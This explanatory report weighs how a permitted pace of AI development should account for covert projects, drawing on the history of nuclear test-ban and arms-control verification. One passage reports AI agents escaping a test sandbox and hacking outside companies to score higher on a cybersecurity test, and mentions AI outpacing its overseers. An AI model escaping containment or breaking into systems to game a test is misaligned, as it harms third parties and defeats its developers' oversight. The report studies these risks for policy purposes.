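# How fast AI development should be permitted when covert projects may go undetected

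## Why would hidden projects matter to a limit on AI development?

An international limit on AI development would be an agreement between states to keep their AI systems below some level of capability, or to limit how fast that level rises. No such agreement exists as of December 2026, but AI researchers, companies and a few officials have been seriously debating one since the summer, and much of the debate is about cheating.

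Suppose the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable AI companies, sign a treaty. Each reports its large data centres, opens them to the other's inspectors and forbids its companies to train any model above a certain size. Either country could still install chips in a building it doesn't report. American officials will wonder whether a warehouse in Guizhou holds unreported chips, and Chinese officials will wonder the same about an air base in Nevada. If either site does, the engineers there can train models without a cap. The companies that obey the treaty have stopped or slowed down, so a hidden project that keeps going will overtake them if it has enough chips and time.

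A *covert project* is AI development that one party, usually a state, hides from the others in breach of an agreement. Better inspection would catch more of these projects but not all of them, so the parties also have to decide how the limit should account for those that inspectors miss. A strict limit stops law-abiding companies from advancing while a covert project continues, but a loose one may let those companies build the systems that the parties signed the treaty to prevent.

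### What a limit would measure

Progress in AI comes from three inputs. *Compute* is the computing power developers use to train AI, run it and do research on it. Algorithms are the methods, including the model's design and training procedure. Data is what a model learns from, which was once mostly internet text and now also includes large collections of practice problems and simulated tasks. The inputs partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm reaches the same result with less compute, and a developer with spare compute can use it to generate data or test thousands of candidate algorithms.

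Engineers measure the size of a training run in *FLOP*, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per adjustable parameter for each word fragment in the training data. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion fragments would therefore take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To add up stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents* (H100e), where one H100e is the performance of a single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format common in training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of that speed would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days.

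Proposals for limits usually count compute because chips are easier to track than algorithms. An algorithm can be sent by email, while advanced chips need power and cooling, and very few companies can make them. The European Union's AI Act already has a compute threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, which triggers extra duties but doesn't forbid anything.

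In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue that the supply chain is so concentrated that both governments could learn how many chips exist by auditing the main chip suppliers. Inspectors would take the suppliers' records of production and sales, subtract the chips at each *declared site* (a data centre that a party has reported under the agreement and opened to monitoring), and use satellite images and electricity consumption as a further check. Any chips left over might be *hidden compute*, meaning AI chips that the parties have not located or cannot monitor.

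The method is sound, but if the records cover ten million chips and are wrong by one per cent, they leave a hundred thousand unexplained, ten times as many as in the example cluster above. The number a state could keep back has to be estimated. Monitoring also has a *detection threshold*, the size below which it cannot reliably detect a prohibited activity. Satellites and electricity meters cannot tell a small enough AI site from an ordinary factory. Negotiators of nuclear test bans faced the same problem with explosions too weak to tell from earthquakes. Choussat and Khoja set out to rule out only *large* hidden projects, so small ones remain possible.

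A limit on AI development could restrict something other than compute. Choussat and Khoja propose placing American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies, with access to staff messages, code and records of what the chips are doing. The inspectors could restrict how long AI agents work unattended, or block the release of a model whose capabilities grew too much in the later stages of training. These rules may fit the dangers better than a FLOP count does. They also address a common objection, that a determined state could feed false workloads to any automatic monitor on its chips. But they work only at sites the inspectors can enter. A site nobody has found is limited only by its number of chips and the skill of its staff, so hidden compute remains central even to an agreement whose rules concern something else.

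### Capping a level and capping a pace

The *permitted ceiling* is the highest AI capability, or the largest training run, that an agreement allows at a given time. The *permitted pace* is the rate at which that ceiling rises, which is zero under a halt. A treaty might cap training runs at 10²⁶ FLOP permanently, or it might start at 10²⁶ and triple the cap every year on a schedule known to everyone in advance. Plan A, a recent proposal, has a rising ceiling.

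A fixed cap on compute, measured in FLOP, allows more capability as algorithms improve. If each year's new methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third, then after two years a run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves what would have taken 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start. Parties who want to hold capability constant would have to lower the cap every year or also restrict research into algorithms. A covert project with a fixed stock of chips can likewise do more with them each year as its methods improve.

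In the 2026 debate, "pacing" AI often means something milder than either kind of cap. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes that governments identify which automated research activities carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. When a company crosses a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift chips and staff toward safety research or toward putting existing AI to use. Under this proposal, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

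### The opposing dangers

The case against fast AI development starts with the automation of AI research. IFP cites the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they expect this research to be fully automated by 2028. A simple forecast from METR, which evaluates AI models, is that more than 99 per cent of research tasks will be automated by 2032. If AI systems then design their successors, jumps in capability that used to come months apart might come every week. People would have less time to test each system before it helped build the next. Choussat and Khoja describe the systems eventually becoming too fast and too capable for their overseers to intervene.

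Developers' control over AI is already imperfect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two other companies, all to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The breach forced OpenAI to pause its training for a time, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Besides loss of control, IFP also lists the risks that new means of attack will arrive before any defence against them, and that a company will gain power over the rest of society because its internal models are so far ahead of everyone else's. The likelihood of these outcomes is uncertain, and IFP allows that full automation might only keep the present trend going. This uncertainty is a stronger reason to want a working way to slow AI development than to slow it now.

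A high ceiling also increases the risk from the signatories themselves. *Breakout time* is the time a party needs to get from its permitted position to a prohibited capability. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it refers to the time a state would need to produce enough material for a bomb. A ceiling closer to the dangerous capabilities shortens the breakout time of every party that has reached it, so the others get less warning if one quits the agreement.

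In American politics, the dominant concern about slowing AI development is that a rival would take the lead. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, in remarks quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026): "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This is a strong argument against slowing down alone. It is considerably weaker against a treaty with inspections, because the Chinese government could then continue only the work it managed to hide. How much weaker depends on how much work it could hide and for how long.

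Raising the permitted pace may not be enough to deal with this fear, because some permitted progress reaches covert projects through publication, copying or theft. The share that does is called *leakage*, and it may be large. Employees move between companies and publish their results, and Choussat and Khoja expect that even a company that stopped both would lose secrets to bribed insiders and spyware. Copying can also happen in the open. American officials accuse Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. A faster permitted pace widens the open companies' lead over a covert project if leakage is low, but if it is high, the covert project speeds up too, and everybody reaches the dangerous capabilities sooner with little change in the gap between them.

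### What a lead is worth

Here, the *lead* is the gap in capability between the permitted frontier and the best covert project. Politicians usually use the word for the gap between American and Chinese companies, but once both countries have signed a limit, the gap between permitted and covert work matters more. American and Chinese companies under the same limit would both be on the permitted side.

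One reason people give for valuing a lead is defence. Bessent said in November that American companies must keep their technological lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is plausible for software, where a better model can find a flaw and help fix it before a weaker model finds it. A lead may also give warning, because people who have worked with a capability for a year know what it can do and what to look for when it turns up elsewhere. It may also give bargaining power, because a government that expects to lose a race has more reason to accept a deal and keep it. IFP wants the United States to extend its lead by tightening chip controls and protecting its models from theft, to gain time and leverage.

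All of this is open to dispute. Choussat and Khoja think that if one country raced ahead, its secrets would soon leak and its rival would catch up. They add that many of the harms do not depend on who leads, because rogue agents or a terrorist with an engineered disease would do damage everywhere, whichever country's AI was involved. Fear of a rival's lead can also provoke sabotage. The Center for American Progress suggests that Chinese leaders may see the greatest danger in an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors, in which case they would see an American lead as itself the threat.

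Much of the disagreement is about whether those ahead in AI can turn their advantage into protection quickly enough. A software patch can go out in days, but a vaccine must still be tested, manufactured and administered even if a very capable AI designed it, so a lead of a few months might add very little protection against a disease. The lead that a treaty ought to preserve therefore depends on which threat its parties have in mind, and a single figure for all threats would be suspect.

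### The diplomatic position in December 2026

"Pacing" entered wide political use on 28 July 2026, when employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Jack Clark (Willison, 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which they said the world does not yet have (Fortune, 2026). They did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and they did not specify what pacing would involve. They wanted the ability to slow down, which is a smaller request than a slowdown and easier for an employer to support.

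OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Anthropic also said the world would benefit from a lawful, verifiable mechanism for coordinated pacing "as soon as possible", as quoted by the Center for American Progress. Both companies had interrupted training after their own models hacked outside systems, and both largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. Neither adopted a formal pause. According to Fortune, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to stagger the release of another. Such delays affect who may use a finished model, but the company can still train the next one.

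Before a US-China dialogue planned for September, the Center for American Progress urged the two governments to set up an emergency line, agree on what counts as a genuine security threat, start a working group on pacing, publish their research on keeping AI under control, and have both presidents issue a joint statement. Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. After Trump and Xi Jinping held a summit in Washington later that week, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue's next meeting is due by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had specified which incidents would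 justify using the channel. Of the Center's five suggestions, the governments took up the emergency line, and they also promised to keep talking.

The two governments did not agree to limit the pace of AI development that autumn either. In a speech in New York in November, Bessent described a dialogue in which they would compare methods for testing advanced models and tell each other about serious incidents. It included no commitment to slow development, as ChinaTechNews.com noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of the technology, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By Bessent's account, they did agree that humans should always take part in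 military decisions that use AI, but that agreement does not limit how fast AI is developed.

No treaty or other binding international rule limits how fast a country may advance AI or requires a government to report its chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

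## How did nuclear test bans treat explosions too small to detect?

In 1958 American, British and Soviet diplomats began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, knowing that a small enough underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. Over the next four decades, governments proposed or agreed to three different limits on the size of tests. A 1960 proposal set the limit roughly where instruments stopped being reliable, a 1974 treaty set it far higher, and a 1996 treaty set it at zero, which no instrument can verify.

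### From a tremor to a yield

An underground explosion sends vibrations through the Earth that seismometers can record thousands of kilometres away. Seismologists summarise the record as a *magnitude*. To calculate the type written mb, they divide the largest swing of the first wave to arrive by the wave's period, take the logarithm and add a correction for distance. Each extra unit of magnitude means a signal ten times as large.

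Detection is the easier part of the job. In 1985 instruments in Norway picked up a Soviet test of a quarter of a kiloton from 3,800 kilometres away, with a signal about thirty times the background noise, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report for the US Congress. (A kiloton is roughly the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 13.)

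Showing that a signal came from a bomb is harder than detecting it. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early negotiations, reports that about ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as those from a 1.7-kiloton test. Seismologists first discard events that are too deep or in the wrong place for a bomb, which ruled out more than 90 per cent of those in the Soviet Union. Then they compare different kinds of wave. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, which makes much stronger waves along the Earth's surface. One American test in the Aleutian Islands had a surface-wave magnitude of 3.9, while an earthquake with the same body-wave magnitude would have had a surface-wave magnitude of about 6.1.

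The last step converts magnitude into yield, Y, in kilotons. For the main Soviet test site, in eastern Kazakhstan, the relation is

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

A one-kiloton test there registers a magnitude of 4.45, and a 150-kiloton test registers about 6.1. Because multiplying the yield by 150 adds only 1.6 to the magnitude, a small error in magnitude produces a large error in the estimated yield. For example, an error of 0.3 changes the estimate by a factor of 2.5.

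### Hiding a test in a cavity

In 1959 Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described how to muffle a nuclear test by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity. If the cavity is large enough, the pressure on its walls is too low to deform the rock permanently, and the seismic waves that travel outward are much weaker. Latter calculated that they could be up to 300 times weaker. In 1966 American engineers set off 0.38 kilotons in a salt cavity left by an earlier explosion, and the waves were only about 70 times weaker than normal, according to *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report by the US National Research Council.

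Waves 70 times smaller mean a magnitude lower by log₁₀ 70, or about 1.85. One kiloton in eastern Kazakhstan would therefore drop from 4.45 to about 2.6. (Dividing the yield by 70 and putting the result into the formula gives 3.1, but the slope of 0.75 does not hold for such small explosions. Below a kiloton the National Research Council uses a slope of 1.0, which also gives 2.6.)

Such a cavity is a major engineering project. Fully muffling a five-kiloton explosion in salt requires a spherical cavity about 86 metres across. The cheapest way to dig it is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times the cavity's volume in fresh water and produces as much brine to dispose of. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres wide at Azgir in Kazakhstan. The cavity was too small to fully muffle the explosion and reduced the seismic waves by a factor of only 12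 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded them, and news reports soon described the event as a muffled test.

### A limit at the edge of detection

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July 1958 to work out how to monitor a complete test ban. Its members had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test of the previous September. They recommended a network of 160 to 170 control posts on land, which they expected to identify 90 per cent of events as large as a five-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to investigate the other 10 per cent, which the Soviet experts estimated at 20 events a year and the Americans at 100.

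New data soon undid the agreement. After further tests in Nevada that October, the American negotiators reported that the network's real threshold was nearer 20 kilotons than five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Latter's cavity theory appeared in the same months. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, compared the problem to Prohibition, when he thought the bootlegger had "a great advantage" over the police.

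On 11 February 1960 the United States proposed banning only the nuclear tests it could monitor. Eisenhower's statement in *The President's News Conference* (1960) listed tests in the atmosphere, in the oceans, in the parts of space where controls were possible, and those underground "which can be monitored". The American delegation in Geneva proposed banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75. It also asked for about 20 inspections a year in the Soviet Union and offered joint research to lower the limit.

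Under the plan, in an outline published by the State Department, the threshold would fall as instruments improved or as the Soviet Union accepted more inspections. American planners did not expect it to reach zero. Another paper in the State Department collection predicted that some undetectable yield would always remain and that accepting the risk of evasion below it would be a "purely political decision". American planners also disagreed about how much cheating the system had to catch. The Defense Department wanted inspectors to visit every unidentified event above magnitude 5. Keeny replied in *Memorandum for the Record by Keeny*, an internal American paper, that deterrence did not need full coverage because only a series of secret tests would threaten American security.

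In March the Soviet government accepted a threshold of magnitude 4.75, but it also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests, and its plan had no quota of inspections. The two governments thus agreed on the limit of what instruments could detect but not on how to treat tests below it. The Soviet plan relied on trust to enforce the ban on small tests, which Eisenhower would not accept in a treaty.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union knew what explosive yield corresponded to a seismic magnitude of 4.75. American experts thought it was about 20 kilotons. Later measurements showed that it was about 10 kilotons in Nevada and 2.5 in eastern Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had not yet tested a bomb underground. A treaty limit of magnitude 4.75 would therefore have restricted Soviet tests in eastern Kazakhstan to a quarter of the yield permitted for American tests in Nevada.

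During the talks, all three governments observed an informal moratorium on testing. The Soviet Union ended it on 1 September 1961 with the largest test series in its history, which it had obviously been preparing for some time. The US government, by contrast, had not even let its weapons laboratories buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for a test. An American panel later concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. Seismometers could not detect such work, which may not have been cheating, since the moratorium covered only explosions.

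In 1962 the United States dropped the magnitude threshold, partly because it was so hard to determine, and proposed a complete ban with inspections. Kennedy asked for eight to ten visits a year in the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev offered two or three. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Both numbers were political judgements, rather than seismologists' estimates, about how much doubt a government could tolerate and, on the Soviet side, also about how much spying the inspectors would do. Even a compromise on five might not have saved the ban, because Kennedy probably lacked the Senate votes for it.

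The treaty the three governments signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests and required no inspections. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support. Radioactive fallout dropped sharply after the treaty, but weapons development hardly slowed because testing moved underground. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground tests by six countries over the next three decades, about one a week.

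The negotiators gave up just before the instruments became good enough. Comparing surface waves with body waves solved most of the identification problem, and by the late 1960s seismologists could do what the United States had demanded in 1963. Romney had estimated that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion, but the number turned out to be about zero. Much of the improvement came from recording underground tests that a complete ban would have prevented, so it doesn't by itself show that the diplomats should have signed and waited.

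### A limit far above the edge

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. The parties had to measure large explosions accurately enough to tell 150 kilotons from 200, and they argued about this for sixteen years. Detecting explosions of this size was no longer the problem, and by 1988 stations outside the Soviet Union could have detected an ordinary explosion of less than one kiloton anywhere inside it.

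American analysts had worked out the relation between magnitude and yield mainly from tests in Nevada, where the rock deep under the site is unusually hot, perhaps partly molten, and absorbs much of a seismic wave's energy. The rock under eastern Kazakhstan is cold and solid and transmits waves strongly, so the same bomb measures 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units higher there. By the formula above, a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test registers about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula, mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, to that reading would estimate about 470 kilotons, three times the legal limit.

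US officials knew of the problem and subtracted a correction. They increased it several times as evidence accumulated, but experts disagreed about how large it should be. In 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about ten of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 might have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. The same methods put about as many American tests over the limit. Random error produces roughly this result when both countries test close to the limit, since about half of tests at exactly 150 kilotons will measure slightly higher. The Office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh, writing in *Physics Today*, likewise blamed mistaken yield estimates for "incorrect claims of Soviet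 cheating".

Random error of this kind gives a cheat limited room, because a government cannot know beforehand whether the error will make its bomb look smaller or larger. Even if estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a government planning a 250-kiloton test takes this risk, and every further test adds to the chance that one will look unmistakably illegal. A systematic error is more dangerous, because a party that understands it better than its rival can exploit it. The two sides can remove it by *calibrating* the site, which means setting off explosions there whose yield both know from some other method.

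The treaty provided for the two governments to calibrate their yield estimates by exchanging geological data and the yields of selected tests, but only after ratification. The US Senate was refusing to ratify partly because it doubted those estimates. To resolve this, the two countries held the Joint Verification Experiment in 1988, in which each let the other's scientists take measurements at its test site. The scientists lowered a cable into a hole beside the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushed the cable, and the wave's speed gave the yield without any seismology. For the Soviet test of 14 September 1988, Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations for the Soviet Joint Verification Experiment of 1988*, calculated 113 kilotons from seismic waves alone, very close to the on-site measurements.

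The parties then agreed to a new protocol with extensive verification. Van der Vink and Paine report that the Senate unanimously consented to ratification on 25 September 1990. Although the treaty's limit was well above the detection threshold, the parties had still had a long dispute about compliance. The treaty had also brought little restraint. It stopped the largest tests, but the number of tests didn't fall and the parties kept developing new warheads.

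In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment described a better-designed threshold that would be lowered in phases. The limit would start at 10 kilotons, which seismologists could already monitor with high confidence, while a network was built to monitor explosions down to one or two kilotons. The limit would then fall as experience showed what the network could detect. Governments never tried this approach. When President Bush sent the 1974 treaty to the Senate, his administration said it would consider further restrictions only after a period of implementation, whose length it did not define.

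### A limit of zero

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids every nuclear explosion, however small. The United States signed it that year, but the Senate declined to ratify it in 1999 (Union of Concerned Scientists, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012). It has never entered into force. An international group of scientists had spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the treaty's monitoring system, so the technical work did not have to wait for a political agreement.

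Some explosions are too small for this system to detect. The National Research Council estimated that its main stations, as of 2007, had an average 90 per cent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion in hard rock across the parts of Asia, Europe and North Africa where seismic waves travel well, and a 10 per cent chance at 35 tons. Tests with a yield below one ton can take place inside a sealed steel vessel, where no known remote method would detect them. The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. A former Russian minister of atomic energy classed anything below one ton as a laboratory experiment, but the US State Department maintains that all the parties understood the ban to mean zero yield.

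A ban on all nuclear explosions makes sense even if some are too small to detect, provided that the undetected tests are worth little. Unlike a low threshold, it also doesn't require anyone to measure a yield. Any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, so the long dispute over the 150-kiloton limit could not happen again in the same form.

### What a small hidden test could achieve

The National Research Council considered the problem from the point of view of a government trying to cheat. A government that must not be caught will want a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. To get that, it has to cut the yield to about a third of what monitors would probably catch. One test is seldom enough, and the chance of escaping detection falls with each additional test. If each test has a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all of them do is 81 per cent for two tests, 73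 per cent for three and about 35 per cent for ten.

Muffling raises the yield that can escape detection, though by less than the arithmetic suggests. If a cavity shrank the seismic waves 70 times, a 2.5-kiloton test would look like a 35-ton one and would probably escape the main stations. But the clearest evidence for a factor of 70 is the 1966 test in salt, which released less than half a kiloton. The Office of Technology Assessment reported the same factor for a small 1985 test in soft rock in Nevada, although the National Research Council considers the amount of muffling there uncertain. The Council says a cautious evader testing in hard rock should count on a factor of no more than 10 to 20 and should not test above half a kiloton. Its seismologists did not consider muffled tests of one to ten kilotons credible for the countries of concern to the United States. An earlier Academies panel,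 in 2002, put the most a state could confidently hide at one or two kilotons.

The panels also considered what a state could learn from small secret tests. Russia and China, which have the most experience, could get useful results, but these would add little to the threat they already pose. A state with less experience might lay some groundwork for a weapons programme, but it would not master weapons more advanced than those it could build without testing. The 2012 panel could not identify any significant advantage from tests below one ton, except that they might help Russia maintain or modernise its stockpile.

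The panel allowed for exceptions, since a single explosion could confirm that engineers had fixed a faulty warhead, or show a new nuclear state that its first design worked, as the Trinity test did for the United States in 1945. In 1962, an American panel under Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Nitze had been more concerned. It estimated that a proposed network would miss explosions below 1.5 to 3 kilotons in the soft rock of Nevada, and that the Soviet Union could still study most of the important principles of weapons design with explosions that small. Later panels could be less concerned partly because the undetectable yields had shrunk, and partly because the nuclear powers had by then run hundreds of tests and had less left to learn.

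### Where the comparison with AI holds and fails

Seismic magnitude was a proxy for an explosion's yield, which was itself a proxy for progress in weapons design. Training compute is a similar proxy for AI capability and needs the same calibration. Two companies can each use 10²⁶ FLOP and end up with models of quite different ability because their methods and data differ, just as explosions of equal yield produced different magnitudes in Nevada and Kazakhstan because the rock differed. A cap based on experience with American models might be far too tight or too loose for Chinese ones. The joint calibration tests of 1988 have a fairly obvious counterpart, in which both governments would run the same evaluations on models whose training compute inspectors had confirmed.

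The results would soon go out of date because algorithms improve every year, whereas Kazakh rock transmits waves much as it did in 1988. Daley adds that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by computing for longer when they answer, without any new training run, so counting training FLOP would not detect these gains. He still supports monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips and power that other states can see, but he does not expect training compute to remain a good measure of capability.

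The 1963 treaty exempted underground tests, which were the hardest to monitor, and testing moved underground and continued at full speed. An AI agreement that capped training runs but left out research on algorithms, because inspectors can't see it, would encourage developers to shift their work in the same way. The Soviet Union also prepared for new tests during the moratorium, and an AI project can similarly do a great deal of work without triggering the event that monitors are waiting for.

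Detection works less well for AI. A bomb releases its energy in an instant, and the resulting waves reach instruments in other countries whether or not the tester cooperates. A training run sends out no comparable signal, so other states have to find the building, its power supply or someone who works there, although they may have months to do so.

The comparison between nuclear tests and AI projects is weakest on how much a successful violator gains. A hidden test mostly provides information about one device, and learning more requires another explosion that might be detected. This is why Eisenhower's planners could tolerate missing a single test. A hidden AI project is closer to a continuous violation. Each model it trains can write code, generate data and run experiments for the next, in the same building and on the same chips, so the project can progress without a new event as detectable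 as an explosion. A finished model is also easier to use, because a state can copy it in hours, whereas a secretly tested warhead must still be manufactured. Daley therefore argues that a system which detects a prohibited training run only after someone has copied the model gives "information, not a warning".

The timing is also worse for an AI agreement. The 1996 test ban came after half a century of testing, when the established nuclear powers could maintain their arsenals using existing data. An AI agreement signed in the next few years would come while developers are still making large discoveries, so a hidden project would have much more to find.

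Between 1958 and 2007, the smallest explosion in hard rock that seismologists could expect to detect fell from several kilotons to about 90 tons. Because a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, this also reduced what a country could achieve with undetected tests. The capability of a given number of chips is not fixed, since better algorithms let a hidden AI project do more each year with the same hardware. Inspectors who could reliably find every cluster above 10,000 chips, but whose detection threshold never improved, would therefore miss more capability every year.

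## When is an undetected violation large enough to matter?

Inspectors will miss some violations of any agreement, so governments have to decide which undetected violations they can tolerate. In the 1970s, American officials worked out a standard for nuclear missile treaties that later officials changed little. Under this standard, a violation matters if it could change the military balance, and verification is good enough if it uncovers such a violation in time to act. Most of the argument since then has been over how large a violation must be to change the balance and how much time is enough.

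### Adequate and effective verification

President Nixon asked the Americans negotiating missile limits with the Soviet Union for an "adequately verifiable" treaty. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, this meant that American intelligence would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk in time for the United States to respond effectively, according to *The politics of verification*, part of a 1980s study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. A treaty could meet this standard even if smaller violations went undetected.

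Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, argued that Soviet leaders faced a "double bind". Cheating on a scale small enough to hide would gain them too little to justify the political risk, and the United States would find out in time if they cheated on a scale that mattered. His argument relied on both countries already having so many weapons that shifting the balance would take a huge effort, which would be very hard to conceal.

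Some critics replied that even a trivial violation showed how the Soviet government treated its promises. Others pointed out that the United States had never found anything the Soviets had successfully hidden, which is true by definition. One senator asked Brown whether his wife would be happy to hear that he had been "adequately faithful". Brown sensibly answered that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". *Verification and risk in arms control*, a paper on the same dispute, likewise recommends comparing the threat from undetected cheating with the threat from an arms race without any treaty.

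The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective". Paul Nitze, who was negotiating a ban on intermediate-range missiles, defined the new word to mean that if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", the United States had to detect it in time to respond and "deny the other side the benefit of the violation" (quoted in Christopher Ford, *FMCT Verification*, 2009). This is close to the definition of "adequate" but stricter about the response, which has to take away what the violator gained as well as punish the cheating. Secretary of State James Baker later added that inspectors should be able to spot patterns of marginal violations, to cover a government that cheats a little every year but never significantly at one time.

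Conservative critics thought the standard had already failed. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* listed Soviet violations it considered militarily significant, including a new long-range missile and missile-tracking radars. The United States had detected both, so the complaint was really that nobody had made the Soviet Union stop, which better detection would not have fixed.

### How much doubt to accept

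Scientists can often calculate the chance that a monitoring system will detect a violation of a given size, but not how high that chance ought to be. An inspector may want 90 per cent, while a 30 per cent risk of exposure might be enough to deter a government tempted to cheat.

Choosing how large a violation inspectors must be able to detect is no easier. One proposal to ban the production of bomb material called the ban adequately verifiable if inspectors could probably detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. That amount averages only one per cent of the stockpile a year, but by SIPRI's estimate it was enough for at least 1,000 nuclear weapons. Brown remarked that a president who called this standard adequate would quite likely end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

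The political scientist Nancy Gallagher studied these disputes in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980* (1990) and in a later book, *The Politics of Verification*. Daley concludes from her history that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable positions and politicians choose within it. In the argument over muffling nuclear tests in cavities, for example, opponents of a test ban assumed suitable rock, flawless construction and no leaks, and then treated any remaining chance of evasion as disqualifying. Supporters stressed how hard the digging would be and what would happen to a government caught doing it. Both sides based their arguments on real physics, which could not settle how much risk to accept.

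Politicians can also exploit the doubt. Nixon told his chief missile negotiator, Gerard Smith, to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Smith thought the president must have known that they would almost certainly refuse. 38 North

*Lessons from the Unhappy History of Verification in North Korea* (2018), published on a website about North Korean affairs, describes verification as "a political judgment in a technical guise".

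### Significant quantities and timeliness goals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, has turned the standard into numbers. Its *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing. Its *timeliness goals* set how soon inspectors should detect the removal of that amount. The 2001 edition of the IAEA safeguards glossary has these values:

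| Material | Significant quantity | Time to turn it into bomb components | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

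When inspectors check a sample of the material, they plan for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a loss where they want high confidence and a 20 per cent chance where they accept low confidence. They usually keep the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. The agency also assumes, pessimistically, that the state has already built and tested every other part of the bomb.

Even so, inspectors could meet these goals and fail Nitze's test. The detection goals roughly match the time a state needs to make the components, so inspectors may raise the alarm just as the state finishes. A state that starts with plutonium metal could finish almost three weeks before the deadline. The goals may still deter a government that fears exposure, but they leave little time to stop a government that is willing to be caught.

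The agency has since made its planning more flexible. The 2022 IAEA glossary describes how inspectors map the routes by which a particular state could get bomb material and set detection targets for steps along them. Inspectors also look for material that disappears in small amounts over a long period, a pattern much like the marginal violations that worried Baker.

### A year's warning in Iran

In 2015 Iran and six world powers, including the United States, agreed on limits to Iran's uranium enrichment. Enrichment uses centrifuges to spin uranium gas and raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. The negotiators set the limits so that Iran's declared plants would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb.

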